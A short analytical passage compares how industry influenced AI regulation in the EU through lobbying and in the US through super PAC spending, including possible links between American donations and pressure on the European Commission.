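European experience suggests that industry can influence AI law without election spending when the dispute is technical. Companies in Brussels used lobbyists, position papers and places in workshops to help bring about a long delay in legal duties. Over the same period, American companies backed by well-funded super PACs failed to get preemption from Congress. But the American request was harder, because the companies in Brussels were asking to postpone duties until the instructions for meeting them were finished, while the American companies wanted Congress to cancel state laws and at first offered nothing in return.

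Election money might matter more when a legislature decides whether to regulate at all. The EU passed its AI Act despite years of lobbying, and no member of Parliament had to fear millions of dollars in hostile advertisements for supporting it. But legislators in California and New York also passed AI safety laws, some of them after super PACs had started threatening legislators who did so. Europe and the United States also differ in many other ways, such as party discipline and the Commission's control over proposals, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of campaign money.

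American election money may also have played a part in European lobbying. American technology executives gave heavily to Trump, whose administration then pressed the Commission on their companies' behalf. No public evidence links a particular donation to a particular threat, and Trump had his own reasons to dislike European fines. But if the donations did buy some of that support, they contributed to pressure on the Commission without appearing in the Transparency Register.
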